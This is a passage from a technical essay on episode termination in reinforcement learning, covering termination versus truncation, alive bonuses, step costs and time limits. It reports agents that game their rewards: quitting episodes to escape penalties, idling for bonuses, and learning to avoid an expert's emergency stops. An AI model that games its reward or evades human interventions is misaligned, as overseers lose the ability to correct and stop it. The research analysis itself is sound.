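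Chane-Sane and colleagues compared this with other methods on flat ground in simulation, with four runs each. Their robot earned an average total reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5 percent of the time. A method that adds penalties to PPO's objective earned 593 and exceeded them 8 percent of the time. Two versions that ended the reward outright earned 0. With so many limits, an untrained robot probably breaks at least one almost constantly. If every violation has the same result, the learner can't tell which actions would bring the robot back within the limits.

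Outright termination can still work if the rules are introduced at the right time. Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real two-wheeled robot that jumps onto tables and does front flips. They cite constraints as terminations, but their episodes end at once if, for example, a motor exceeds its torque rating. Their curriculum activates termination rules only after a set number of training iterations or, in some tasks, some time after the robot has learned to follow its reference. Fahmi and colleagues point out that ending episodes early discourages violations here because the robot earns a positive reward on an average step, so a shorter episode means a lower return.

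### Learning to get back up

If every failure ends the episode, the policy never sees what happens afterwards and may not learn to recover. Peng and colleagues' characters needed separate policies for getting up, and a combined controller switched to one of these policies when a character fell.

Lei and colleagues wanted a single policy that could perform a move and get up after a fall, so they began some episodes with the robot on the ground. They produced these starting positions by switching off the robot's simulated motors and letting it drop. But a fallen robot breaks the tracking limits immediately, so these episodes would end before it could move.

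Their solution is a tolerance window. While the robot's shoulder height is far from the reference, the episode ends only after 150 consecutive steps (three seconds) of bad tracking. At all other times, a single bad step ends it. During recovery, the robot also earns extra reward for raising its shoulders and turning its body upright.

The researchers tested the parts of this design on one motion, a long tai chi sequence. When training included falls but no tolerance window, every episode ended after one step. With the window but without a mixture of fallen and normal starts, episodes lasted about 150 of the possible 500 steps. That is the length of the three-second window, so the robot was using it up without standing. With the full design, episodes reached 500 steps.

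Learning to recover from falls increased training from 2,500 iterations, for a policy that only followed the motion, to about 16,000 for the full design. The finished policy got up from falls in about 0.7 seconds on average, compared with about 1.6 seconds for the next fastest method. It also worked on a real robot.

Being too lenient is also risky, because a robot that can continue after a mistake might never correct it. *Stubborn* (2026), which also trains motion tracking and fall recovery together, compares several termination probabilities and describes a pattern "consistent with a reward-hacking tendency", in which the robot prioritizes maintaining some other stable motion over following the reference.

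### Letting the learner decide when to stop

All these rules require the designer to know in advance what a hopeless state looks like. In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use the learner's own value estimates instead. Their method, "learn to stop", stores the estimates from recent episodes. At each step, it compares the current estimate with the median of the stored estimates for that step, and ends the episode if the current one is too low.

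A low estimate can also mean that the agent has reached somewhere unfamiliar, where it still has a lot to learn. The method therefore measures how much the current experience would change the learner's estimates. Suppose the median value at step 40 is 20 and the current estimate is 15. The episode would normally end, but if the measured change is twice its usual size, the threshold drops to 10 and the episode continues.

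Liu and colleagues developed the method for learners that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. An unproductive episode takes up simulation time and also fills their memory with data that teaches them little. In one experiment, agents had to cross mazes with long dead-end branches. As the mazes got longer, the ordinary learner's average score over five runs dropped to about 60 out of 100, while the average for the learner that could end episodes early hardly changed. The researchers also report faster learning on two standard sets of simulated control tasks.

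Unlike the rule about falls, this kind of stopping doesn't penalize the agent for reaching a bad state. The published algorithm stores the last step like any other, with no mark that the episode ended there, so the learner still counts the reward that would have followed. This makes the stop a truncation. It changes what data the learner collects, but it wouldn't remove the reward for miming on the ground.

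The method also depends on estimates that are poor early in training. If a route looks bad until a large reward at the end, the learner might abandon it every time and never correct its estimate. To reduce this risk, the method starts only after an initial period of training, and it makes the agent's actions more random when episodes keep stopping early. *ESPO* (2026), which uses value estimates to decide when to cut off a language model's response during training, likewise does not use its stopping rule until those estimates have settled.

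## When the agent seeks or avoids the end of the episode

A termination rule also determines which rewards the agent can still collect. An agent that can influence when the episode ends may learn to end it early to avoid further negative rewards, or to prolong it to collect more positive ones. The choice depends mainly on whether the rewards it expects from continuing add up to less or more than zero.

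### The sign argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. After a terminal state, the learner counts all future reward as zero.
2. Training makes an action more likely when its expected return is higher than that of the alternatives.
3. In some state the agent can end the episode at once, and the total reward it expects from continuing is negative.

The agent receives no more reward after the episode ends. Training therefore makes it more likely to end the episode if it expects a negative total from continuing, and teaches it to avoid the end if it expects a positive one. It can learn to avoid the end even when the end is the goal, if the reward for reaching the goal is smaller than what it gives up by stopping.

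The third premise is about the return the agent can expect under its current policy. An unskilled agent can learn to end the episode early even in a task where a skilled agent would get a high return.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for testing learning algorithms, includes a simple example. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. The agent should keep going in the version where every reward is +1, but leave immediately in the version where every reward is −1. Subtracting a constant 2 from the reward at each step therefore reverses the best policy.

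As noted earlier, such a constant is harmless in a task that never ends. In an episode of T steps, however, adding c to every reward changes the return by

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by cT without discounting. If every episode has the same fixed length, this change is the same for every policy and does no harm. But if the agent can affect T, the constant favours some policies over others. With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, an episode that ends after 100 steps loses 63.4, and one that ends after 10 steps loses only 9.6.

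*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of the argument for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. It shows that, for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action offers it more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death as soon as it can. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour.

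These theorems cover only rewards that all have the same sign. Most training rewards mix positive and negative terms, so the designer has to work out the total.

### A step cost that makes the pit attractive

Designers often add a step cost to make the agent hurry. In the corridor, with a cost of 0.1 per step, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of 10 − 0.7 = 9.3, and one that walks straight into the pit gets −0.3. An unskilled agent might take 40 steps per attempt on average, reaching the goal one time in five and otherwise falling into the pit. Its average return is 0.2 × 10 − 40 × 0.1 = −2, so it would do better to walk straight into the pit.

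Walking to the goal is still the best policy, as it is for any step cost below 2.5. But the unskilled agent can't yet reach the goal reliably. With attempts this long, trying is better than quitting only if the agent succeeds more than 37 percent of the time.

We can calculate the direction of the policy gradient for the coin-flip agent. From cell *n*, its episodes last another *n*(10 − *n*) steps on average, ignoring the time limit. With a penalty of c per step, the value of cell *n* is therefore *n* − c*n*(10 − *n*).

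| Step cost | Value after a step left from cell 3 | Value after a step right from cell 3 | Return of a skilled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | −2.8 | −3.2 | 7.9 |

With a step penalty of 0.3, moving left from the start has the higher expected return, so training pushes the agent toward the pit. As the agent moves left more often, it reaches the goal less often, which makes trying to reach the goal even less worthwhile.

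One fix is to add a termination penalty for falling into the pit. For the unskilled agent with a step cost of 0.1, the return from walking straight into the pit is 1.7 higher than the average return from trying. A penalty of 2 is not enough to reverse this preference, because failed attempts also end in the pit. A penalty of P lowers the return from walking straight in by P and the average return from trying by 0.8P, so it closes the gap by only 0.2P. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.7/0.2, or 8.5.

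The penalty can also be too large, because the agent has a third option. It can pace back and forth until time runs out, which gives it a total step reward of −10 and avoids the penalty.

| Termination penalty | Walk straight into the pit | Try for the goal | Pace until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **−0.3** | −2 | −10 |
| 9 | −9.3 | **−9.2** | −10 |
| 20 | −20.3 | −18 | **−10** |

For this agent, only a penalty between 8.5 and 10 makes trying the best of the three.

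### False optima in a pendulum and a humanoid

In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) found that termination can both remove and create false optima in the same task, which is to keep a simulated pendulum upright. At each step, their controller applies a torque equal to the pendulum's angle from upright multiplied by one adjustable number, θ, so a negative θ pushes the pendulum back up and a positive θ pushes it further over. Because θ is the only number to adjust, they could plot the average result for a range of θ values and see every optimum in that range.

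The controller's cost was the squared angle plus the squared torque, summed over 200 steps. With no early termination, the best setting of its parameter θ was about −0.1, and there was a false optimum near 0, where the controller saves effort by letting the pendulum hang down. Ending each episode when the angle passed 2 radians (about 115 degrees) created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller drives the pendulum past the limit to avoid further costs. A pendulum hanging straight down adds π², or about 9.9, to the cost at every step, whereas an episode that has ended adds nothing more.

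Termination helped when rewards were positive. Hämäläinen and colleagues turned each cost x into a reward of e⁻ˣ, which is 1 when the cost is zero and approaches 0 as the cost grows. An upright pendulum with no torque receives 2 per step, 1 for its angle and 1 for using no torque. A hanging pendulum with no torque still receives the second 1, half the maximum. Ending the episode removes that reward, and the false optima disappeared in their plots. Keeping the costs and adding an alive bonus had the same effect.

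They also used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to walk, ending episodes when any body part other than the feet touched the ground. The policy had more than two million parameters, so they plotted how the reward changed along two random directions around the best policy they had found. Here too, termination removed local optima. This is weaker evidence than the pendulum plot, because two directions can easily miss an optimum. The evidence that termination can also create a false optimum comes only from the pendulum.

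Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ended an episode when a humanoid robot's torso dropped too low. The robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet. Batra and colleagues' algorithm was designed to find as many different ways of moving as possible, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have settled on the same one.

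Dharna and colleagues give another reason to end episodes at a fall. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground, the penalties for wasted energy lower the score of the good steps before the fall. Termination prevents those penalties, but by the sign argument it also reduces the penalty for falling. If walking itself brings negative reward, as it may for a clumsy robot with a high energy penalty, the robot can fall to avoid further energy penalties.

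### Agents that quit

Irpan describes a coworker's agent that was being trained to navigate a room. The episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Because negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were too hard to get, the agent learned to leave quickly and finish with a reward of 0. The account is secondhand and has no figures, but the mechanism is the same as in the corridor.

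ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter summary of a Chinese article, describes a game in which wolves hunt sheep. A wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a boulder and lost 0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. The wolves had learned to hit the boulder, which ended their run and lost them fewer points than chasing sheep without catching any.

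The penalty for hitting the boulder equaled the penalty for ten seconds of delay, so a failed chase that lasted longer was worse than hitting the boulder right away. If a typical chase lasted 20 seconds, for example, a wolf would have to catch a sheep in more than one chase in ten to make hunting worthwhile. The game had a termination penalty, but it was too small to deter wolves that rarely caught a sheep.

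One of the designers blamed the short training, and with more iterations the wolves learned to catch sheep. This fits the reward, since a quick catch earns nearly 10. These wolves presumably still chased sheep often enough to learn. Longer training is not a reliable fix, though, because an agent that always quits stops collecting the experience it needs to improve.

### Agents that stay alive and do nothing else

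Suppose the corridor's designer adds an alive bonus of 0.3 to offset the step cost, leaving a net bonus of 0.2 per step. Idling for all 100 steps earns 20, while walking straight to the goal earns 10 + 1.4 = 11.4. An agent that can observe the time does best by pacing and then entering the goal on step 99, for a total of 29.8.

Let the net bonus be b per step and the time limit be H steps. An episode that ends at step T earns bT in bonuses, which equals bH − b(H − T). The first term is the same for every episode, so the bonus acts as a penalty of b for each step remaining before the time limit. An agent that falls into the pit on step 3 is penalized 19.4, and one that reaches the goal on step 7 is penalized 18.6, so the bonus discourages success almost as much as failure.

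This is less of a problem for walking robots, because walking well doesn't end the episode. A robot that walks gets both the bonus and the reward for moving forward, so standing still is not the best policy, though it can still be a local optimum.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes training simulated robots on standard walking tasks by making random changes to a simple controller and repeatedly adjusting it in the directions that raise the score. The humanoid earned 5 points per step as long as it had not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps was worth nearly 5,000 points. The method produced robots that stood still for the whole episode.

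Earlier researchers had considered this task solved at scores of 2,500 or 5,280. A robot that stood still without falling would have easily passed the lower score. The paper used 6,000 instead, so the robot must earn about 1,000 points on top of the bonus. But a robot that falls on step 100 while trying to walk loses 4,500 points of the bonus. If walking well earns an extra 1,000 points, trying to walk raises the average score above that of standing still only if the robot falls that early in fewer than about 18 percent of its attempts.

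The paper's remedy was to subtract the bonus during training and restore it only for the final evaluation. With this change, the method reached a score of 6,000. *ClipUp* (2020), which trained similar controllers with a related method, had the same problem on the humanoid and on a simpler two-legged walker. It also removed the bonus and scored over 6,000 on the humanoid.

Removing the bonus does not always work. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker ten times with each bonus of 0, 1 and 5, then tested all the policies without the bonus. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, training got stuck on policies that fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 the walker balanced but never stepped.

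The difference may come from how the learners explore. *Simple random search* suggests that the designers of these tasks added the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. Such policies keep moving, so they are less likely to end up standing still and more likely to fall. The controllers in that paper chose their actions without randomness, whereas Reda and colleagues added random noise to the actions during training. They also used a different simulator, so the comparison can't show whether exploration explains the difference.

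Reda and colleagues found that training was more likely to get stuck on standing still when the policy chose target angles for the joints than when it chose forces. With target angles, the policy can keep the walker standing by giving the same command at every step. They avoided this by first training the walker from a wider range of starting poses, from which a single fixed command is less likely to keep it upright.

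### Comparing the remedies

To stop an agent from quitting, designers commonly use an alive bonus, a termination penalty, or rewards that are never negative. The table compares the first two in the corridor, with a step cost of 0.1 and attempts at the goal that average 40 steps. For each, it gives the range of values that make trying for the goal better than both walking into the pit and pacing until time runs out.

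| Attempts that succeed | Termination penalty | Alive bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 to 22 | 0 to 0.183 |
| 1 in 5 | 8.5 to 10 | 0.046 to 0.133 |
| 1 in 20 | none works | 0.086 to 0.108 |

An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts needs a pit penalty above 64 to keep it out of the pit, but any penalty above 6.8 makes pacing back and forth better than trying for the goal. Some alive bonus always works, but the range of bonuses that work narrows toward 0.1 as the agent gets worse. A bonus of 0.1 exactly cancels the step cost, so the designer could leave out both. Discounting would still give the agent a reason to hurry. At γ = 0.99 with no step cost or bonus, the goal is worth 9.4 on the seventh step and 3.7 on the 99th. The pit is worth 0, so no agent gains by ending the episode there.

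A penalty that depends on the time left also works at every level of skill. Suppose an agent that falls into the pit receives all the step penalties it would have received by staying until the time limit. Every failed attempt then has a total return of −10, the same as pacing, while every successful one has a return above zero. Trying is therefore the best option if the agent has any chance of success, and arriving sooner still gives a higher return. The time limit has to be fixed, and the value function needs the time as an input to predict the penalty accurately.

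#### Choosing the size of a penalty

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used similar arithmetic to test published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, it could compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. In those seven, the collision penalty was too small compared with the rewards a car could earn before crashing.

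The paper also suggests a way to choose the size. The designer decides how often the car may crash before it would be better not to drive at all, and sets the penalty so that the car breaks even at that point. If a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash costs P, a car that succeeds with probability p breaks even when

10p = (1 − p)P

For driving to be worthwhile only when the agent crashes less than once per 1,000 drives, the crash penalty P must be 9,990. Under all nine published reward functions, driving was worthwhile even at the crash rate the paper roughly estimates for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

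A car at the start of training crashes far more often than that, so a penalty of 9,990 could teach it never to move. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests two solutions. Designers can start from a policy that already drives well, or they can start with a small penalty to guide learning and, as the driving improves, raise it to the full size that reflects what they want.

#### Bonuses and positive rewards

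Alive bonuses remain common in robotics. *HuMBLE* gives its humanoid a constant reward at every step, both to discourage early termination and to keep the total reward positive. Such a bonus works only if its condition is set correctly. In *PhySA* (2026), an experiment with a humanoid robot used a bonus that required a height of at least 1.1 metres, a threshold copied from a taller simulated robot. The new robot stood only 0.793 metres tall, so it never received the bonus and lost 10 points at every step. The mistake turned a reward for staying up into a constant penalty, which gives an agent a reason to end the episode. Lowering the threshold to 0.61 metres raised the share of steps that earned the bonus from 0 to 94.1 percent.

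Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend combining termination with non-negative rewards, so the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus or penalty. Their conversion from costs to rewards also keeps each reward term between 0 and 1, which makes value functions easier to learn. However, when they optimized sequences of torques for the pendulum, the search converged more slowly with these rewards than with the original costs. The conversion also gives very bad states almost the same reward as moderately bad ones, so an agent can neglect one term and still collect the others.

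In tasks where success ends the episode, positive rewards can give the agent a reason to avoid finishing, just as an alive bonus can. Suppose the corridor agent earns *n*/10 each time it enters cell *n*, plus the usual 10 at the goal. Walking straight to the goal earns 13.9, but walking to cell 9 and then pacing between cells 8 and 9 earns 83.8. Learned rewards can cause the same problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed on the top rung of a ladder, where its learned reward was high, instead of completing the level and ending the game.

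Knox and Stone (2014) found a similar problem when people rewarded agents by hand to train them. The trainers tended to give more positive than negative reward, so an agent that valued future reward highly could gain more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone then let the task continue after the goal, which reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. In the corridor with a net bonus of 0.2, suppose each arrival at the goal sends the agent back to cell 3 and the clock keeps running. A skilled agent then completes 14 trips in 100 steps and earns 160, while idling still earns 20.

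Positive rewards also make every ending a penalty, including endings that the designer added for safety. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop an agent while it trained to improve on an existing policy. One experiment gave no reward or penalty for these stops but treated them as terminal states. The agent still learned to avoid being stopped, abandoning the existing policy's behaviour, and its success rate collapsed. The loss of all later reward outweighed everything else the agent was supposed to learn. The paper's solution was to treat each stop as truncation.

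## What the learner assumes comes after the end

Treating a stop as truncation changes one term in the learner's update. A learner that bootstraps trains its estimate for each state toward a *target*, the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. It drops the discounted estimate if the next state is terminal, but if the episode was truncated, it keeps the estimate and computes it for the state in which the episode stopped.

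| How the episode ended | Target |
|---|---|
| Termination | r |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) |

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it walks, and γ is 0.99. If it could walk forever, walking would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. A time limit then stops an episode while the robot is walking well. If the learner treats the stop as truncation, the target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which agrees with the estimated value of walking. If it treats the stop as termination, the target is 1, about the same as if the robot had fallen.

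If the robot can't observe the time, the learner can't distinguish these last steps from any others, so it averages the conflicting targets. With a limit of 300 steps, its estimate settles at about 75. The last action of each episode then gets a score of 1 − 75 = −74, although the robot did nothing wrong.

Widely used software made this mistake easy to make. The environment library OpenAI Gym returned the same signal, "done", whenever an episode stopped for any reason, and many programs dropped the second part of the target whenever they received it. *Handling Time Limits*, a page from Gym's successor, Gymnasium, marks code that does this as incorrect. Gym has returned separate signals for termination and truncation since version 0.26. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

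The opposite mistake is to keep the second part after a true terminal state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the learner then predicts reward that never arrives. In the corridor, a network might estimate a value of 4 for the pit because it has learned similar values for nearby cells. Falling in would then look as good as reaching cell 4. No later update would correct the estimate, because no step ever starts in the pit.

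A third mistake comes from automatic restarts. Many simulators start a new episode as soon as one ends, so the next observation they return belongs to the new episode. If time runs out in cell 9 and the agent restarts in cell 3, a program that doesn't account for the restart adds the value of cell 3 instead of cell 9. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a software library, prevents this by storing the final observation separately. For algorithms that train on stored experience, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) recommends storing the last state rather than its value, because a value computed when the episode stopped would go out of date as training changes the policy and the estimates.

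### Two kinds of time limit

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the right target depends on why the limit exists. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has to get as far as it can in ten seconds. Reward after the limit doesn't count, so the learner should treat the limit as terminal. The value of a state then depends on how much time is left, so the agent has to observe the remaining time. In other tasks, the limit exists only to give the learner more varied experience, as when a robot is meant to keep walking for as long as its user wants. The learner should then treat the limit as truncation.

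A two-state example shows why the agent needs to observe the time in the first case. The agent starts in state A, where waiting gives no reward and jumping to state B gives a reward of 1. The agent can never leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of ten steps, jumping on the last step gives a total reward of 1, while jumping on the first gives 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that can't observe the time does best by never jumping.

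Pardo and colleagues also compared three Q-learning agents in a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, standing still gave 0, and each episode lasted three steps.

| Treatment of the limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Terminal, time not observed | Heads for the nearest goal, even when it is too far away to reach |
| Terminal, time observed | Heads for a goal within reach, and otherwise stands still |
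| Truncation | Heads for the most rewarding goal |

The second agent has the best policy for three-step episodes, and the third has the best one for unlimited time. The first agent's policy suits neither task. Its estimates are wrong because it bootstraps on two steps out of three, which passes part of the value near a goal to cells farther away. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. By the formula in the paper, a cell two moves from the goal gets 31, one three moves away gets 20, and one four moves away gets 12, although an agent four moves away can't arrive in time. Methods that use full observed returns avoid this error, but they still can't learn when to jump in the two-state example unless they observe the time.

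The researchers then trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks with fixed time limits, using ten runs for each. Adding the remaining time to the observations made training more stable and improved the results on several tasks. Without it, PPO often learned as quickly at first but then stopped improving. Better agents survive until the limit more often, so they produce more of the conflicting targets. Without discounting, the conflict is larger, and training often failed completely.

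On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent that observed the time learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain extra distance. This is the right behaviour if only distance within the limit counts, but the robot would fall if the episode continued.

When the aim was to hop indefinitely, treating the time limit as truncation worked much better than treating it as terminal. An agent trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent had to keep pushing a cube to new targets. After training on 50-step episodes, it reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than an agent that had treated the limit as terminal.

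The wrong target causes a further problem when an algorithm trains on stored experience. As the agent improves, it runs out of time in different states, so old targets no longer fit its behaviour. In a grid task with 30 runs per setting, Q-learning rapidly got worse as its memory grew. When the learner bootstrapped at the time limit, memory size made almost no difference.

Many programs that ignore the distinction still work fairly well. Pardo and colleagues suggest this may be because the limit is so long that agents rarely reach it, the observations contain clues about the time, or the discount factor is low enough to hide the conflict.

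Truncation also depends on the quality of the estimate V(s′). At a time limit the estimate is usually adequate, because the agent visits the same states in the middle of other episodes. It is less reliable when a rule always stops the agent in the same place, because the learner has no data on what would have followed and must generalize from nearby states. *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. In principle, truncating at the boundary would have stopped Irpan's navigation agent from escaping its penalties by leaving the room. But if every episode stopped there and the learner kept its estimates in a table that starts at zero, the boundary's entry would stay at zero, and truncation would have the same effect as termination.

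### Imitation learning and the sign of a learned reward

In the examples so far, the designer chose the rewards and could work out whether they made ending an episode worthwhile. In *adversarial imitation learning*, the algorithm learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and for each step it outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent gets more reward for acting like the expert.

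Researchers have used several formulas for this reward. The table gives their values with natural logarithms.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank the steps in the same order, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these algorithms implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. By the sign argument, the first formula therefore favours prolonging the episode and the second favours ending it early, whatever the expert did.

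In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so its D is 0.5. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never takes the step from 2 to 1, so that step has a D of 0 and earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the always-positive formula gives the expert's route a return of 1.78 and the agent's detour 2.44, so the agent gains by not copying the expert even though the discriminator is as accurate as it can be.

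The bias can also help an agent, which makes it hard to notice. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step, which is an alive bonus. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

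The same formula failed completely on two tasks that a robot arm had to finish quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. The always-negative formula instead fails on tasks where the agent needs to survive. The third formula can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative. Agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

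Implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* tested three implementations of GAIL, the best-known algorithm of this kind, on its two small tasks about ending an episode. Two matched the expert on the task where the agent should stay but did worse than random choice on the task where it should leave. The third succeeded only on the task where the agent should leave. A researcher who used only one of the tasks could have mistaken an implementation's bias for skill.

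#### A learned reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward for having finished. After the last step, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves. The discriminator sees this state in both the expert's episodes and the agent's, and learns a reward r(sₐ) for it. The return from the last step T becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(sₐ) + γ²r(sₐ) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(sₐ)/(1 − γ)

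If the expert finishes quickly and the agent takes longer, the absorbing state appears more often in the expert's data, so reaching it earns a high reward. If the expert stays upright and the agent keeps falling, the state appears more often in the agent's data, so reaching it earns a low reward.

The discriminator that always outputs 0.5 would now also give a reward of 0.69 for every step in the absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, every episode would have a return of 69, however long it lasted, so the hidden alive bonus would disappear. With this change, the researchers' agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks. They let the value function learn the post-episode reward step by step, because training was much less stable with the closed formula on the right.

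*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a drawback of this method. It turns a task with a definite end into one that never ends, and the programmer has to add the extra state to each environment.

The method also leaves the information in the termination rule available to the learner. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, uses two standard tasks to explain the problem. In CartPole the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues' change lets every algorithm use this information equally well, but we still can't tell much from an algorithm's success about what it learned from the expert.

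The library therefore recommends testing such algorithms on episodes of fixed length. By default, it blocks several of them from training on episodes that can end early. It allows exceptions, such as when the rule for ending an episode is trivial and the task is hard. A rule that ends the episode when a robot falls, for instance, gives the learner almost no information about how to solve a Rubik's cube.

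### Curiosity without an end signal

Research on curiosity has the same leak. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied what agents learn without any task reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. A network predicted the result of each action, and the agent's reward was the prediction error, so unfamiliar situations earned more.

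This reward is never negative, so if the learner had counted zero reward after a lost game, the agent would have had a reason to stay alive whether or not it was curious. In many games, staying alive is most of what a player needs to do. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 per step and 0 on death is enough for a high score.

The researchers therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. Their learner treated the start of the next game as an ordinary next state, so its target was r + γV(s′), with s′ at the beginning of a new game. Using the restart state this way would be a bug in the robot example, where the robot would have kept walking from where it was, but it is accurate here because the agent does play again.

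The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict what would happen and earned little reward. Depending on how the network represented the screen, curious agents scored more points than random ones in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games. The end signal can't explain these results. The games' design may still have helped, since a game that sends the player back to familiar ground after a mistake gives a curious agent a reason to avoid mistakes.

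*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared the two treatments directly on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents that trained on curiosity alone explored more rooms when their returns continued after a lost game. The paper compares this to a person who tries a difficult jump to reach a secret room. If the attempt ends the game, the person loses only the time needed to play back to the same point. A learner that counts no reward after a lost game treats the same loss as the end of all reward and becomes too cautious.

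If the return for game points continued into the next game, however, an agent could gain by losing on purpose and starting over. Suppose it can reach a reward of 100 in 50 steps and then lose at once. At γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 61 at the start of the game, but collecting it repeatedly across games is worth 155. Burda and colleagues avoided this by adding two value functions, one for points, whose return stops at the end of a game, and one for curiosity, whose return continues. Agents trained on both rewards explored more rooms this way than when both returns stopped, but their average scores were about the same.

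### Stops that exist only during training

In the emergency-stop experiment from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the agent learned to avoid an expert's stops, and failed at its task, only because each stop cut off later reward. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently. The method rewards the agent for staying close to an existing policy and normally gives −1 for each stop. The experiment set that −1 to zero, so the existing policy was already the best one and training should have left it unchanged. Because this correct result was known in advance, the experiment isolates the effect of termination especially well.

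Treating each stop as truncation changed the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 if the expert intervened and 0 otherwise. The paper also justifies this choice on theoretical grounds, because ending the task at a stop changes how the environment behaves, and the method's proofs assume that this behavior stays the same.

Truncation removes the hidden penalty, but restoring the −1 can still mislead the agent. In one test, the expert stopped the lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether, while an agent also rewarded for staying close to the existing policy learned to land. In a test where the expert reacted 32 steps late, agents trained only to avoid stops succeeded 1 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for agents with the added reward.

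Each stop still prevents the learner from seeing what would have come next. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 99 percent of normal-length episodes, the success rate fell to 61 percent. When the expert instead missed 99 percent of the moments that called for a stop, the success rate stayed at 95 percent.

The experts in all these tests were programs, and the researchers report the test with zero reward for only one task. The size of the effect will probably vary with how much reward a stop cuts off. But its direction follows from the target, so we should expect the same direction wherever later rewards are mostly positive and the learner treats a stop as the end.

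### Stops that belong to the task

The expert's stops were a training aid, and the finished lander flies without them. Other stops continue after training. A passenger who dislikes how a car drives can end the ride, and the car then earns nothing more from it. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled this situation. An outside observer assigns a hidden cost to each of the agent's actions, and the costs add up. At each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

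ρ = 1/(1 + e^−(C − b))

where C is the total cost so far and b sets how tolerant the observer is. With b = 6, an agent that has caused no cost faces a 0.25 percent chance of being stopped at each step, and can expect about 400 more steps. At a total cost of 3 the chance is 4.7 percent, which leaves about 21 steps. At a cost of 6 it is 50 percent, which leaves two.

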